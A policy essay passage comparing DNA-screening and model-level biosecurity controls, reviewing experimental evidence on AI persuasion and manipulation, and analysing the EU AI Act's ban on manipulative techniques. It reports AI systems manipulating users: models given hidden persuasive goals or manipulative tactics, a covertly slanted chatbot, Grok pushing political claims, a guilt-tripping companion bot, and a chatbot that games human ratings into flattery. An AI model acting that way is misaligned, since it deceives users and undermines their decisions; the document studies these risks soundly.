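Surveillance and treatment are the last controls to act, after an attack or accident has infected people. They reduce deaths per attack, and halving those deaths lowers the expected toll as much as halving the number of attempts. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, add that good preparation may discourage attackers, since an attack that health services can contain achieves less. This effect is more plausible for governments, which weigh gains against losses, than for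 people who want to kill at random.

This control costs money but doesn't restrict research, and it also helps against natural epidemics. However, the Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) describes the US system as structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of biological threat. Even a perfect system could respond only after the first victims had fallen ill.

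### Models or materials?

People who work on biosecurity broadly agree that several controls are better than one, but they disagree about which to rely on most. Mehta and Hopkins report that researchers still regard DNA synthesis as the key point for stopping misuse, because that is where a sequence on a computer becomes physical material. A control at that point applies whether the attacker used a closed model, an open one or a textbook. A supplier also judges a specific order, while a model's provider often has to guess whether a question comes from a student or a terrorist.

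In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening of nucleic acid synthesis, along with scientists, security experts and leaders of American DNA manufacturers. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the main groups of signatories. The signatories warned that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons might "meaningfully erode", and Ossoff (2026), a US senator, quoted this passage to the White House. AI companies have an obvious interest in a control that somebody else operates. The manufacturers would bear the cost, although firms that already screen would benefit if their competitors had to do the same.

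The case for putting controls in the model starts with the gaps in DNA screening. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that there are many ways to modify DNA without making it from scratch. She regards screening as necessary but only one tool among many. Screening does not address chemical weapons, which the Code places in the same risk category. A government with its own laboratories may not need to order DNA from a commercial supplier. A database of known dangers is least useful against new ones, where a very capable model could add the most risk.

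A provider may also have evidence that a supplier lacks. Anthropic could see thousands of messages from one researcher over several weeks, whereas a supplier may see a single order. But the provider doesn't know what happens in the laboratory. NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* (2026) makes this point about responsibility in general, noting that the developer knows what its model can do, the researcher knows the project's purpose and the laboratory controls the experiment. This is a good argument for having all of them send warnings to one authority. Monrad and colleagues want better channels to law enforcement, and under the new American policy flagged DNA orders already go to federal authorities. Wider sharing would bring more innocent scientists to the attention of the police.

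The invented five-stage attack from earlier shows how the two kinds of control depend on each other. The attacker had a 1% chance of obtaining a scarce material and a 50% chance at each of the other four stages. A model that raises those four chances to 60% roughly doubles the overall chance of success, and a materials control cancels the increase if it stops just over half of the attempts that would otherwise obtain the material. If the model helps perfectly with all four stages, the overall chance rises sixteenfold, and the control has to stop about 94% of those attempts, which leaves less room for mistakes in screening.

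Limits on models mainly delay access to help with known weapons, so control over materials seems the better long-term defense against inexperienced attackers. Limits on the most capable models are more useful against skilled groups that want new weapons. Neither the EU nor the US has made both kinds of control binding. EU law imposes duties on providers of the most capable models but doesn't yet require anyone to screen DNA orders. The US has a binding screening policy for federally funded research but relies mostly on disclosure and voluntary agreements for models.

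## Manipulation of large groups by AI models: the argument and the evidence

Unlike a biological attack, mass manipulation doesn't require materials that suppliers can refuse to sell. It does require an audience, and much of the dispute about the risk is over how large that audience would be. Researchers have shown that models can change the minds of people who agree to a conversation, but they know much less about what happens when people aren't paid to have one.

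### Persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion and nudging

Persuasion is any influence meant to change what a person believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the person's ability to reason. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, makes this distinction and treats deception, the deliberate causing of false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation. Coercion and nudging are related but separate.

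A used-car dealer could use persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion or nudging to sell a car. If he shows a buyer the service record and the fuel costs, he is persuading her with reasons she can check. If he describes crashes until she is too frightened to compare prices, he is manipulating her, even if every word is true. If he says a car had one previous owner when it had four, he is deceiving her. If he keeps the keys to her old car until she signs, he is coercing her, because he removes her options. If the order form includes a warranty unless she crosses it out, he is nudging her.

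Manipulation can do harm in two ways, according to Akbulut and colleagues. A car dealer who frightens a buyer to disable her judgement wrongs her even if she walks out. If she overpays, the money she loses is a second harm. Researchers can find attempts at manipulation by reading a model's replies, but to measure whether those attempts succeed, they have to compare what people think and do with and without the model.

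### The Code's definition and the argument behind it

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The Code emphasises multi-turn conversations and influence that people don't notice or can't reasonably detect.

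The definition lists persuasion as one of the means, so only the word "distortion" keeps it from covering a model that convinces millions of people with accurate facts about vaccines. The Code doesn't explain that word. Unlike the AI Act's separate ban on manipulative practices, it also doesn't expressly require significant harm.

The two targets also call for different evidence. Swinging an election requires reaching many voters, while misleading a central bank governor might take only one persuasive conversation. The experiments described below all used ordinary members of the public, so they provide very little evidence about decision-makers.

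The case for regulating models on these grounds seems to need four premises:

1. Models can change what people believe and do.
2. More capable models do it better.
3. Somebody can use them to do it on a large scale without people noticing.
4. The result harms society.

### Conversations that change political opinions

The first premise has strong support. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin, Rand and colleagues had 2,306 Americans chat with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Support for the model's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, according to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). The effect was larger on people who opposed that candidate. Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris model moved 3.9 points, about four times the effect of video advertisements in the 2016 and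 2020 elections, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. Scientific American reports that the team also tested about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. Opposition supporters there moved by up to 10 points, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025).

These are points on a scale, not votes. Someone whose support for Harris rises from 10 to 14 out of 100 almost certainly still votes for Trump. Participants also knew that the model would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes, so the study didn't test hidden influence.

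The largest set of experiments covers political issues instead of candidates. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 issues with one of 19 models. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and, in a typical setup, moved opinions by about 9 points out of 100. Conversations with two of the models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than 200-word messages written by the same models. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a smaller American study, found no clear advantage for interaction, but the British experiments are stronger evidence because they are larger.

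Models can also be more persuasive than professional campaign material. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. In the first experiment, a conversation with a model raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign-style video. The comparison somewhat favors the models, since the video lasted no more than a minute and a typical chat lasted seven turns.

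Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruiting 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for cash prizes. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them 4.6 points further. Two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

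The same team tested behaviour with real money. People talked to a model or to a professional fundraiser about the charity Save the Children, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to the model gave about 21 pence more and those who talked to a fundraiser gave about 7 pence more. The sums were small, but the result shows that the effect extends beyond survey answers.

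### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

The political experiments mostly measure persuasion of any kind, but Akbulut and colleagues studied manipulation in particular. They ran nine experiments with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India, with 10,101 participants in total.

Participants first stated a view on a policy, on how to split an investment between a safe fund and a risky one, or on which of two food supplements they preferred. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

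- The first group read information cards that favoured one side.
- The second chatted with a model that had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side, but had instructions not to invent facts or deceive.
- The third chatted with a model that had a hidden goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics.

Afterwards everyone stated their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious, and the researchers debriefed participants.

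For each group, the table gives the share of participants who switched to the side the cards or model favoured, counting only those who had started on the other side. It also gives the share who committed money. The odds ratios compare each chat group with the group that read cards.

| Outcome | Cards | Model with a goal | Model told to manipulate | Odds ratios, in that order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
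| Switched sides: policy | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83 and 2.10 |
| Switched sides: finance | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05 and 3.44 |
| Switched sides: health | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79 and 1.42 |
| Committed money: policy | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 and 1.25 |
| Committed money: finance | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.38 and 1.52 |
| Committed money: health | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.02 and 1.16 |

As in the trials with biology beginners, the odds ratios look larger than the raw differences. In finance, the odds ratio was 3.44, but the share of people who switched didn't quite double.

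The largest effect was also in finance, among people who already leaned toward the model's position. Their views became markedly stronger in 17% of cases with cards, 42% with a model given only a goal and 49% with a model told to manipulate. In health, the model given only a goal was no better than the cards at changing people's minds and significantly worse at strengthening their views. Health participants found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable, and the cards, which looked like reviews by other users, were unusually convincing. In the results for money, only the differences in finance were statistically significant.

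Results in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company that tests a model only on Americans may learn little about its effect on Indians.

The comparison with cards doesn't isolate the effect of manipulation, because a conversation may simply help people engage with a technical subject. Akbulut and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the finance results. The difference between the two chat groups is more informative about manipulation, and it was often small.

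### Manipulative tactics don't reliably predict success

In the policy experiments, instructions to manipulate raised the share of replies containing at least one manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%. The share of people who switched sides rose only from 46% to 49%, which could easily be due to chance. In the health experiments, the same instructions did make a significant difference. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model manipulates doesn't consistently predict whether it succeeds. Some tactics were associated with more belief change, and others, such as appeals to fear and guilt, with less.

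Measurement error may partly explain why the researchers found no link, since mislabeled tactics could hide a real one. They used another AI model to label the tactics, and it was right about 95% of the time on clear examples. On difficult examples, its labels matched ordinary people's answers only 57% of the time.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for everyday advice on topics such as loneliness, investing and privacy. Some versions of the model had a hidden aim that was either beneficial or harmful, such as making the user more dependent on it. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement before and after the conversation. The researchers then scored the conversations with four published methods for detecting manipulation, and none of the scores tracked how far participants' beliefs had moved.

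Shen and colleagues also asked language models to predict the shift directly. The predictions correlated with the real shifts at about 0.3 to 0.5, accounting for roughly 9% to 25% of the variation between people. They outperformed the detectors but were too weak to replace experiments on people.

A provider that filters out manipulative language could therefore make its model more honest without making it much less influential. The filter would still be worth having if manipulation wrongs people even when it fails. But a low rate of manipulative replies is not evidence that a model can't change minds.

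### Do more capable models persuade better?

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments provide the best evidence on the second premise, because the team varied several things separately. These are the estimated gains, in points on a 100-point opinion scale:

| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, of about the same size but with different further training | 3.5 |
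| Further training of open-weight models to choose persuasive replies | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 |

More compute makes models more persuasive, but developers can get the same gain with less of it. Further training for persuasion raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9. This made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which used roughly fifty times as much training compute. The small model took about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, far below the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. This result is the main evidence for the objection that models trained with relatively little compute may be enough.

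Personalisation, which the Code names and which worries many people most, added less than half a point on average and never more than one. Argyle and colleagues found that messages tailored to the reader weren't clearly more persuasive than generic ones. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which tailored messages worked better, and suggest that different definitions of personalisation may explain the conflict. These experiments didn't test messages based on years of someone's private conversations, which reveal much more than a few facts about a stranger.

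Chen and colleagues believe that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their own ranking doesn't fit this well. Claude models ranked first and Grok models last, although Grok 4, at its release, had scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a broad expert-level exam. Instructing the models to rely on information made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17 points to 13. Differences between companies' training methods seem to affect persuasiveness at least as much as general ability does.

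The second premise is therefore true but weaker than the corresponding premise about biology. The newest model in any of these experiments is Claude Sonnet 5, and none of them tested a model as capable as Fable 5. A ten-minute chat may also be the wrong test for such models, since general ability might help more when an agent can run a campaign for months.

### Many claims, some of them false

Much of the models' advantage comes from the amount of text they produce. In the 2026 contest, they answered almost at once with messages averaging 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also reduced the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all groups of humans and models, the number of such claims predicted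 persuasion very well.

This looks more like honest argument than manipulation if the claims are true. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinions by an estimated 16 points, or 26 among people who initially disagreed, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

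The false claims don't seem to cause the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Errors appear to be a by-product of producing so many claims. A developer could therefore perhaps improve accuracy without losing much else, but this also removes a natural check on manipulation. In the 2026 experiments, people were hardly more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims were false.

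Vargiu and Nai report that in Lin and colleagues' study, models that supported right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than models that supported their opponents in all three countries, despite instructions to stick to the facts.

Whether this is manipulation depends on intent. Under Akbulut and colleagues' definition, deception has to be deliberate, so a model that makes many claims and gets some wrong isn't clearly deceiving anyone. If the people running a campaign know about the errors and keep using the model, they come much closer to deception.

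### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

All these studies paid people to have a particular conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states. Everyone used it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the researchers secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against the user's position on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants had a normal chatbot. At the end, some of this second group had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

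Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions differ from person to person), while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The effects on support for a monthly payment of $1,500 were about 1 percentage point for the hidden persuasion and 21 for the open conversation. The uncertainty range for the smaller effect was −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect may be zero.

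The main difficulty was getting the subject into the conversation. After five weeks, the hidden arguments had reached only a third of the people they were meant for. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economics news story to the service for all groups, which raised the final share to 60%.

Low exposure doesn't explain the whole difference. If the effect came entirely from the 60%, it was about 0.057 standard deviations each (0.034 ÷ 0.6), still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark evidently persuades people much less than a sustained argument does.

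A side experiment gives more reason for concern. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and 60% of the effect remained three weeks later. A slant can therefore work fairly well when users raise the subject themselves. Although few people ask a chatbot about basic income, a great many may ask about the candidates in the week before an election.

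### How long the effects last

After a month, about a third of the effect on candidate preference remained in Lin and colleagues' study, as did 36% to 42% of the effect of GPT-4o conversations in the 2025 British experiments. The 2026 contest with the debaters and fundraisers had the longest follow-up. Five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The fundraising conversations had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.

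This decay matters less for an election than for most other uses of persuasion, because a vote is a single decision on a known date and a campaign could concentrate its conversations in the final days. A campaign to change what a society believes for years would have to keep repeating those conversations.

### Reaching enough people

The third premise concerns reach. A rough formula puts the pieces together:

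votes gained = people contacted × share who talk to the model × share of those who change their vote × share of changes that last until the election

Even a persuasive model changes few votes if few people talk to it. In a hypothetical campaign that contacts a million voters, if 2% of them talk to the model, 10% of those change their vote and a third of the changes last, the campaign gains about 670 votes. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimated that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with about $100 through traditional campaigning, but it also found that small audiences and low response rates made chatbot campaigning hard to expand.

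A company whose chatbot people already use doesn't have this problem. If 50 million of its users vote, a shift of one percentage point would be 500,000 votes, even if hardly any single user had changed. The experiment by Velez and colleagues can't show that such a shift would happen, since its estimate is compatible with zero and concerns an obscure policy, but it also can't rule one out. They argue that a company would have to persuade users openly to have a meaningful effect, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to anger users. That is probably right about large shifts, but it is less reassuring about a shift of one point, which could decide a close election.

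Labels warning people that they are talking to an AI may not protect them much. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that a model was equally persuasive whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. Suspecting a motive seems to protect people more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people were harder to persuade when they thought the model was politically biased. Telling users who gave a model its instructions might therefore help more than telling them that it is a model.

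### Real campaigns

Known cases outside the laboratory are less impressive than the experiments. In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, which was far too clumsy to stay hidden. Velez and colleagues cite the incident as an example of what people fear, a company's chatbot pushing a political message on its users.

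Foreign influence operations have mostly used models as writing tools. In 2024 OpenAI reported banning accounts behind several such operations. Russian operators had used its models to generate and translate comments and articles, and an Iranian group had used them to write articles for websites that posed as news outlets. OpenAI said its models had not meaningfully increased the operations' engagement or reach.

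In these cases the models mainly saved the operators labour. The operators relied on posts and articles rather than the long conversations that were so effective in experiments, and the models of 2024 were much weaker than today's. The poor results are therefore only weak evidence about what a campaign could achieve now. Akbulut and colleagues state that their tests do not cover this use of models as a tool for producing misleading content.

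Hackenburg and colleagues note reports that political campaigns and covert operations now also use AI for two-way text conversations with voters. Such conversations leave few public traces, so the known cases probably overrepresent campaigns that were careless or that a provider could observe. A group that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would not appear in OpenAI's reports.

### When does persuasion harm society?

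The fourth premise is the hardest to test, because changing people's minds isn't bad in itself. In the experiment on conspiracy beliefs, persuasion by an AI model made people less confident in unfounded claims. Cheap persuasion could also help a small charity compete with a rich lobby. If two parties use equally good models on the same voters, their efforts may largely cancel out.

Opposing sides' efforts to persuade people with AI won't cancel out if only one side has the best model, or if the company that makes it favours a side. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access, providers could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, all the models always argued for the position the researchers assigned. That is reasonable for a debate about the minimum wage, and it suggests that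 the models' makers hadn't used this power on ordinary political topics.

Harm to society is therefore most plausible where influence is hidden, one-sided and hard to escape. Those conditions depend on who controls the model and how people come to use it, which an experiment with one user and one model can't measure. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their tests only partly address manipulation of groups.

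### Why OpenAI and Google DeepMind disagree

The two companies responded to this evidence in opposite ways. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model's abilities require stronger safeguards. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its equivalent, the Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind's nine experiments developed from the tests it reported for Gemini 3 Pro under that framework.

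Part of the disagreement is about what counts as severe. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracked only harms that were sudden or irreversible and on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A biological attack could easily meet that standard, but a stolen election might not, for much the same reasons that it falls outside California's definition of catastrophic risk. Google DeepMind's framework covers manipulation that changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and leads to severe harm, so it could more easily include damage that builds up over many conversations.

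They also disagree about where to intervene. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The bans of 2024 came from early investigations of this kind. This approach fits the evidence that a model's raw ability matters less than its further training, its instructions and its audience. But investigations begin after people have started to misuse a model, don't work for open-weight models, and offer no protection if the company itself is steering its users.

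Testing a model before release, as Google DeepMind does, can show how persuasive it is, and repeated tests could show whether that ability is growing. But it is hard to choose what level of persuasiveness should trigger stronger safeguards, because results vary by subject and country. In Google DeepMind's experiments, the same model was very effective in finance and hardly effective in health. A company could therefore report a reassuring or an alarming figure by picking the subject.

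OpenAI has the better case against treating persuasion as another capability with a single danger level, but that isn't a good reason to stop measuring it. Signatories to the Code must assess harmful manipulation even if their own frameworks don't track it. They must also define its risk tiers in terms of capability, although the experiments suggest that training, instructions and audience matter more than capability.

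## Rules against subliminal and other manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans companies from selling or using AI systems that manipulate or deceive people into significantly harmful decisions. The ban applies regardless of how capable the model is or whether the company tracks persuasion in its own safety framework. It originally covered only subliminal messages. Legislators kept the word "subliminal" when they broadened the ban, although psychologists have found little evidence that such messages change important decisions.

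### The four conditions

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the ban into four conditions, and it applies only if all of them hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to one they wouldn't otherwise have made.
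4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The fifth condition in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* is a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm. Suppose an investment app's chatbot invents a deadline and a customer puts her savings into a bad fund. If she had already decided to buy the fund before the chat, the invented deadline did not cause her purchase, so the condition is not met, however dishonest the chatbot was.

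Authorities don't have to prove that anybody's behaviour changed. Following EU consumer law, the European Commission asks whether the technique is likely to appreciably impair the judgement of an average member of the group it targets. When a system tailors its manipulation to one person, authorities can consider the effect on that person instead. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and its significance depends partly on its severity, its duration and the victim's vulnerability. A bruise is normally too minor, while encouragement to self-harm clearly qualifies. The Commission says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

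### From inaudible sounds to manipulation in general

The Commission's April 2021 proposal covered only subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour. Its example was an inaudible sound that keeps truck drivers driving longer than is safe. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found the Commission's examples almost fantastical and expected the rule to have little practical effect. Few sellers would admit intending to distort behaviour, and a seller could avoid the question of intent by offering a general system for customers to configure. Harm can also build up from events that are each too minor to count. Consumer law already covered much of what remained.

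Legislators addressed some of these objections. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, dropped the requirement of intent in a November 2022 draft (quoted in *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*, Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023). The European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques to the ban in its June 2023 version (examined in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023).

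| Text | Techniques | Is intent necessary? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Subliminal | Yes | Physical or psychological, to a person |
| Council, November 2022 | Subliminal | No, an effect is enough | Physical or psychological, to a person |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | No | Significant harm to a person or group |
| Final Act, 2024 | As in Parliament's text | No | Significant harm to a person or group |

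These changes mostly widened the ban, but Parliament also narrowed it by requiring that the harm be significant and that the technique appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. A company that deliberately used subliminal sounds and caused mild distress might have broken the 2021 version but probably wouldn't break the final one.

Parliament also wanted to exempt subliminal techniques used in approved therapy if patients consented. Franklin and colleagues warned that the EU's medicines agency didn't regulate digital therapies, so approval might mean little. The final Act leaves the exemption out of the article, but a recital protects lawful medical treatment.

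### What counts as subliminal

In psychology, a subliminal stimulus is strong enough to affect behaviour but too weak or brief for the person to notice. Bermúdez and colleagues set out, and then reject, a narrow definition under which a technique is subliminal only if people remain unaware of the stimulus itself. One experiment used faint vibrations in car seats and seatbelts to tell drivers about their energy use. They appeared to drive more economically, including those who reported feeling nothing.

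The paper's proposed broad definition covers techniques that are likely to leave people unaware of any one of three things: the attempt to influence them, how the influence works, or its effects on their decisions, values or beliefs. For example, Uber has shown drivers who were about to stop work a message that they were, say, $6 short of earning $40. This meets the broad definition because drivers may not realise that the company picked an arbitrary target to make stopping feel like a loss. It isn't subliminal in the narrow sense, because drivers can read the message.

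Bermúdez and colleagues defend the broad version on practical grounds. Perception varies from person to person and with tiredness, so a flash that one viewer can't see may be obvious to another, and a regulator would struggle to call it subliminal in general. The narrow version also misses most of the AI influence that worries people, which uses visible words and images.

The obvious objection is that few people can explain how a well-made advertisement works on them. The paper replies that a technique must predictably leave people unaware, and that the ban still requires distortion and harm. The reply is sound, but it means the other conditions mostly determine what is banned.

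The European Commission adopts the broad definition in nearly the same words. Most of its examples are narrow, such as images that flash by too quickly to notice and sounds masked by other sounds, but it also includes two broader ones, drawing attention away from something and altering a user's sense of time.

The choice of how broadly to define "subliminal" mattered more in early 2023, when the draft covered only subliminal techniques. A visible trick can now count as manipulative or deceptive instead. The broad definition still matters for hidden influence that uses true statements and no pressure. For example, the chatbot in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, which had secret instructions to argue about basic income, could count as subliminal because users didn't know about the attempt to influence them.

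### How strong are subliminal effects?

The popular idea of subliminal advertising comes largely from James Vicary, an American market researcher who claimed in 1957 that flashing messages at an audience had raised sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola. He later admitted inventing the data. *Who does Red Bull give wings to?*, a study of subliminal advertising, reports a correlation of only about 0.06 between such messages and people's choices in pooled experiments.

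If people split evenly between two drinks, a correlation of 0.06 means about 53 in 100 choose the advertised one after the hidden message, and 47 in 100 without it. The effect is about 0.12 standard deviations, a third of the effect of the single open conversation in Velez and colleagues' experiment, although the two studies measured different things. It would matter if it worked on millions of people outside a laboratory, but there are several reasons to doubt that it does.

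The effects of subliminal stimuli fade quickly. Bermúdez and colleagues cite research in which the effects disappeared within a tenth of a second, and other work suggesting that a hidden stimulus triggers an action only if the person already intends it. The effects of familiar images may last longer. *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos* (Muscarella, Brintazzoli and colleagues, 2013) reports effects on behaviour after more than five seconds. That is still far too short for an advertisement to influence what someone buys the next day.

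Hidden messages also seem to help little with complicated choices that involve a good deal of inference, such as choosing a mortgage or a candidate. In *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?*, Remiszewski, Łacny and colleagues (2026) asked 40 people to make 60 decisions each, such as whether a friend should hire someone. The word that determined the right answer flashed by between two strings of random letters. When the word was plainly good or bad, such as "clever" or "stupid", people answered correctly 58% of the time, against 50% by chance. When they had to combine the word with a fact they had read openly, they were right 54% of the time. When they also had to draw an inference, they did not reliably beat chance.

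Some of the reported effects may not be unconscious. *The Conscious Side of ‘Subliminal’ Linguistic Priming* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Sorrel and colleagues, 2025) pooled experiments on how hidden words affect the processing of grammar and found that participants could partly see the words. *Progressing, not regressing*, a paper on research methods, found reliable measures of awareness in only 4 of the 18 experiments it analysed. But researchers may now be too strict about what counts as unconscious. *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception* reports that people can guess a hidden stimulus correctly without consciously seeing it, so tests that treat correct guesses as evidence of awareness miss some unconscious processing.

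An AI system could in principle adjust its flashes to each viewer's threshold. But *Remaking “The Unconscious” Paradigm, Act I* tested images adjusted in this way and found that the truly imperceptible ones changed neither people's bodily responses nor their behaviour. The Commission also mentions brain–computer interfaces and "dream-hacking", for which today's evidence is a poor guide.

Subliminal manipulation in the narrow sense is a weak danger. Replication Index's *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that negotiate on someone's behalf. Such an agent can openly flatter, create urgency or choose arguments that suit a particular person, so it hardly needs hidden images. The danger is more real in the broad sense, but the word "subliminal" may lead companies to look for flashing pictures when they should be checking what their chatbots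 are instructed to do.

### The ban applied to four cases

An online shop's AI system infers that a customer worries about her health and shows her an advertisement for vitamins written for anxious people. She may not know how the advertisement works on her, so the second condition is arguably met. The European Commission says that personalised advertising isn't manipulative in itself, but that it is manipulative to secretly read people's emotions and charge them more at a weak moment. Even if the vitamin advertisement is manipulative, €20 spent on useless vitamins isn't significant harm. If the system sold her a ruinous loan in the same way, the ban could well apply. Consumer law has no such threshold of harm, so it works better against the vitamin advertisement.

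In the second case, a companion chatbot tells a user it will be heartbroken if she logs off. She can see what it is doing but feels too guilty to leave. Franklin and colleagues use guilt trips as an example of manipulation that its target may recognise, and the Act's recitals cover influence that people notice but can't resist.

The harm is harder to establish. Staying for another 20 minutes hurts nobody, but doing so every evening for a year might make the user lose sleep and friends. According to the Commission, an AI companion that makes users emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour, can fall under the ban, while one that is merely humanlike and engaging does not.

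Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, doubts that the Act will prevent this kind of slow damage, because each conversation that contributes to it seems insignificant. The Commission does count cumulative effects, so the Act can cover such damage, but a regulator would need months of private messages and some way to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in the user's life. This is somewhat easier if the user is a child, because Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic situation, and doesn't require proof that the system impaired an informed decision. Loneliness isn't on that list, so a lonely adult has to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

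In the third case, nobody intended manipulation. A developer trains a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, people rate flattering answers more highly, and the chatbot learns to flatter. When a user asks whether to put her savings into a restaurant, the chatbot praises her hopeless plan. The Act says "purposefully manipulative", but the European Commission reads this to include manipulation that a system learned by itself, for example by gaming human ratings. The Commission excludes incidental manipulation, provided the company took appropriate measures against likely harm.

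Franklin and colleagues suggest drawing this line by asking whether the behaviour is random or forms a systematic pattern that training rewarded. The flattery is purposeful by that test, though a court might find this a strained use of the word. A company that measured the flattery and did nothing about it would be in a much weaker position than one that tried to remove it. The authorities would still have to show that the praise, rather than the user's own enthusiasm, plausibly led her to invest.

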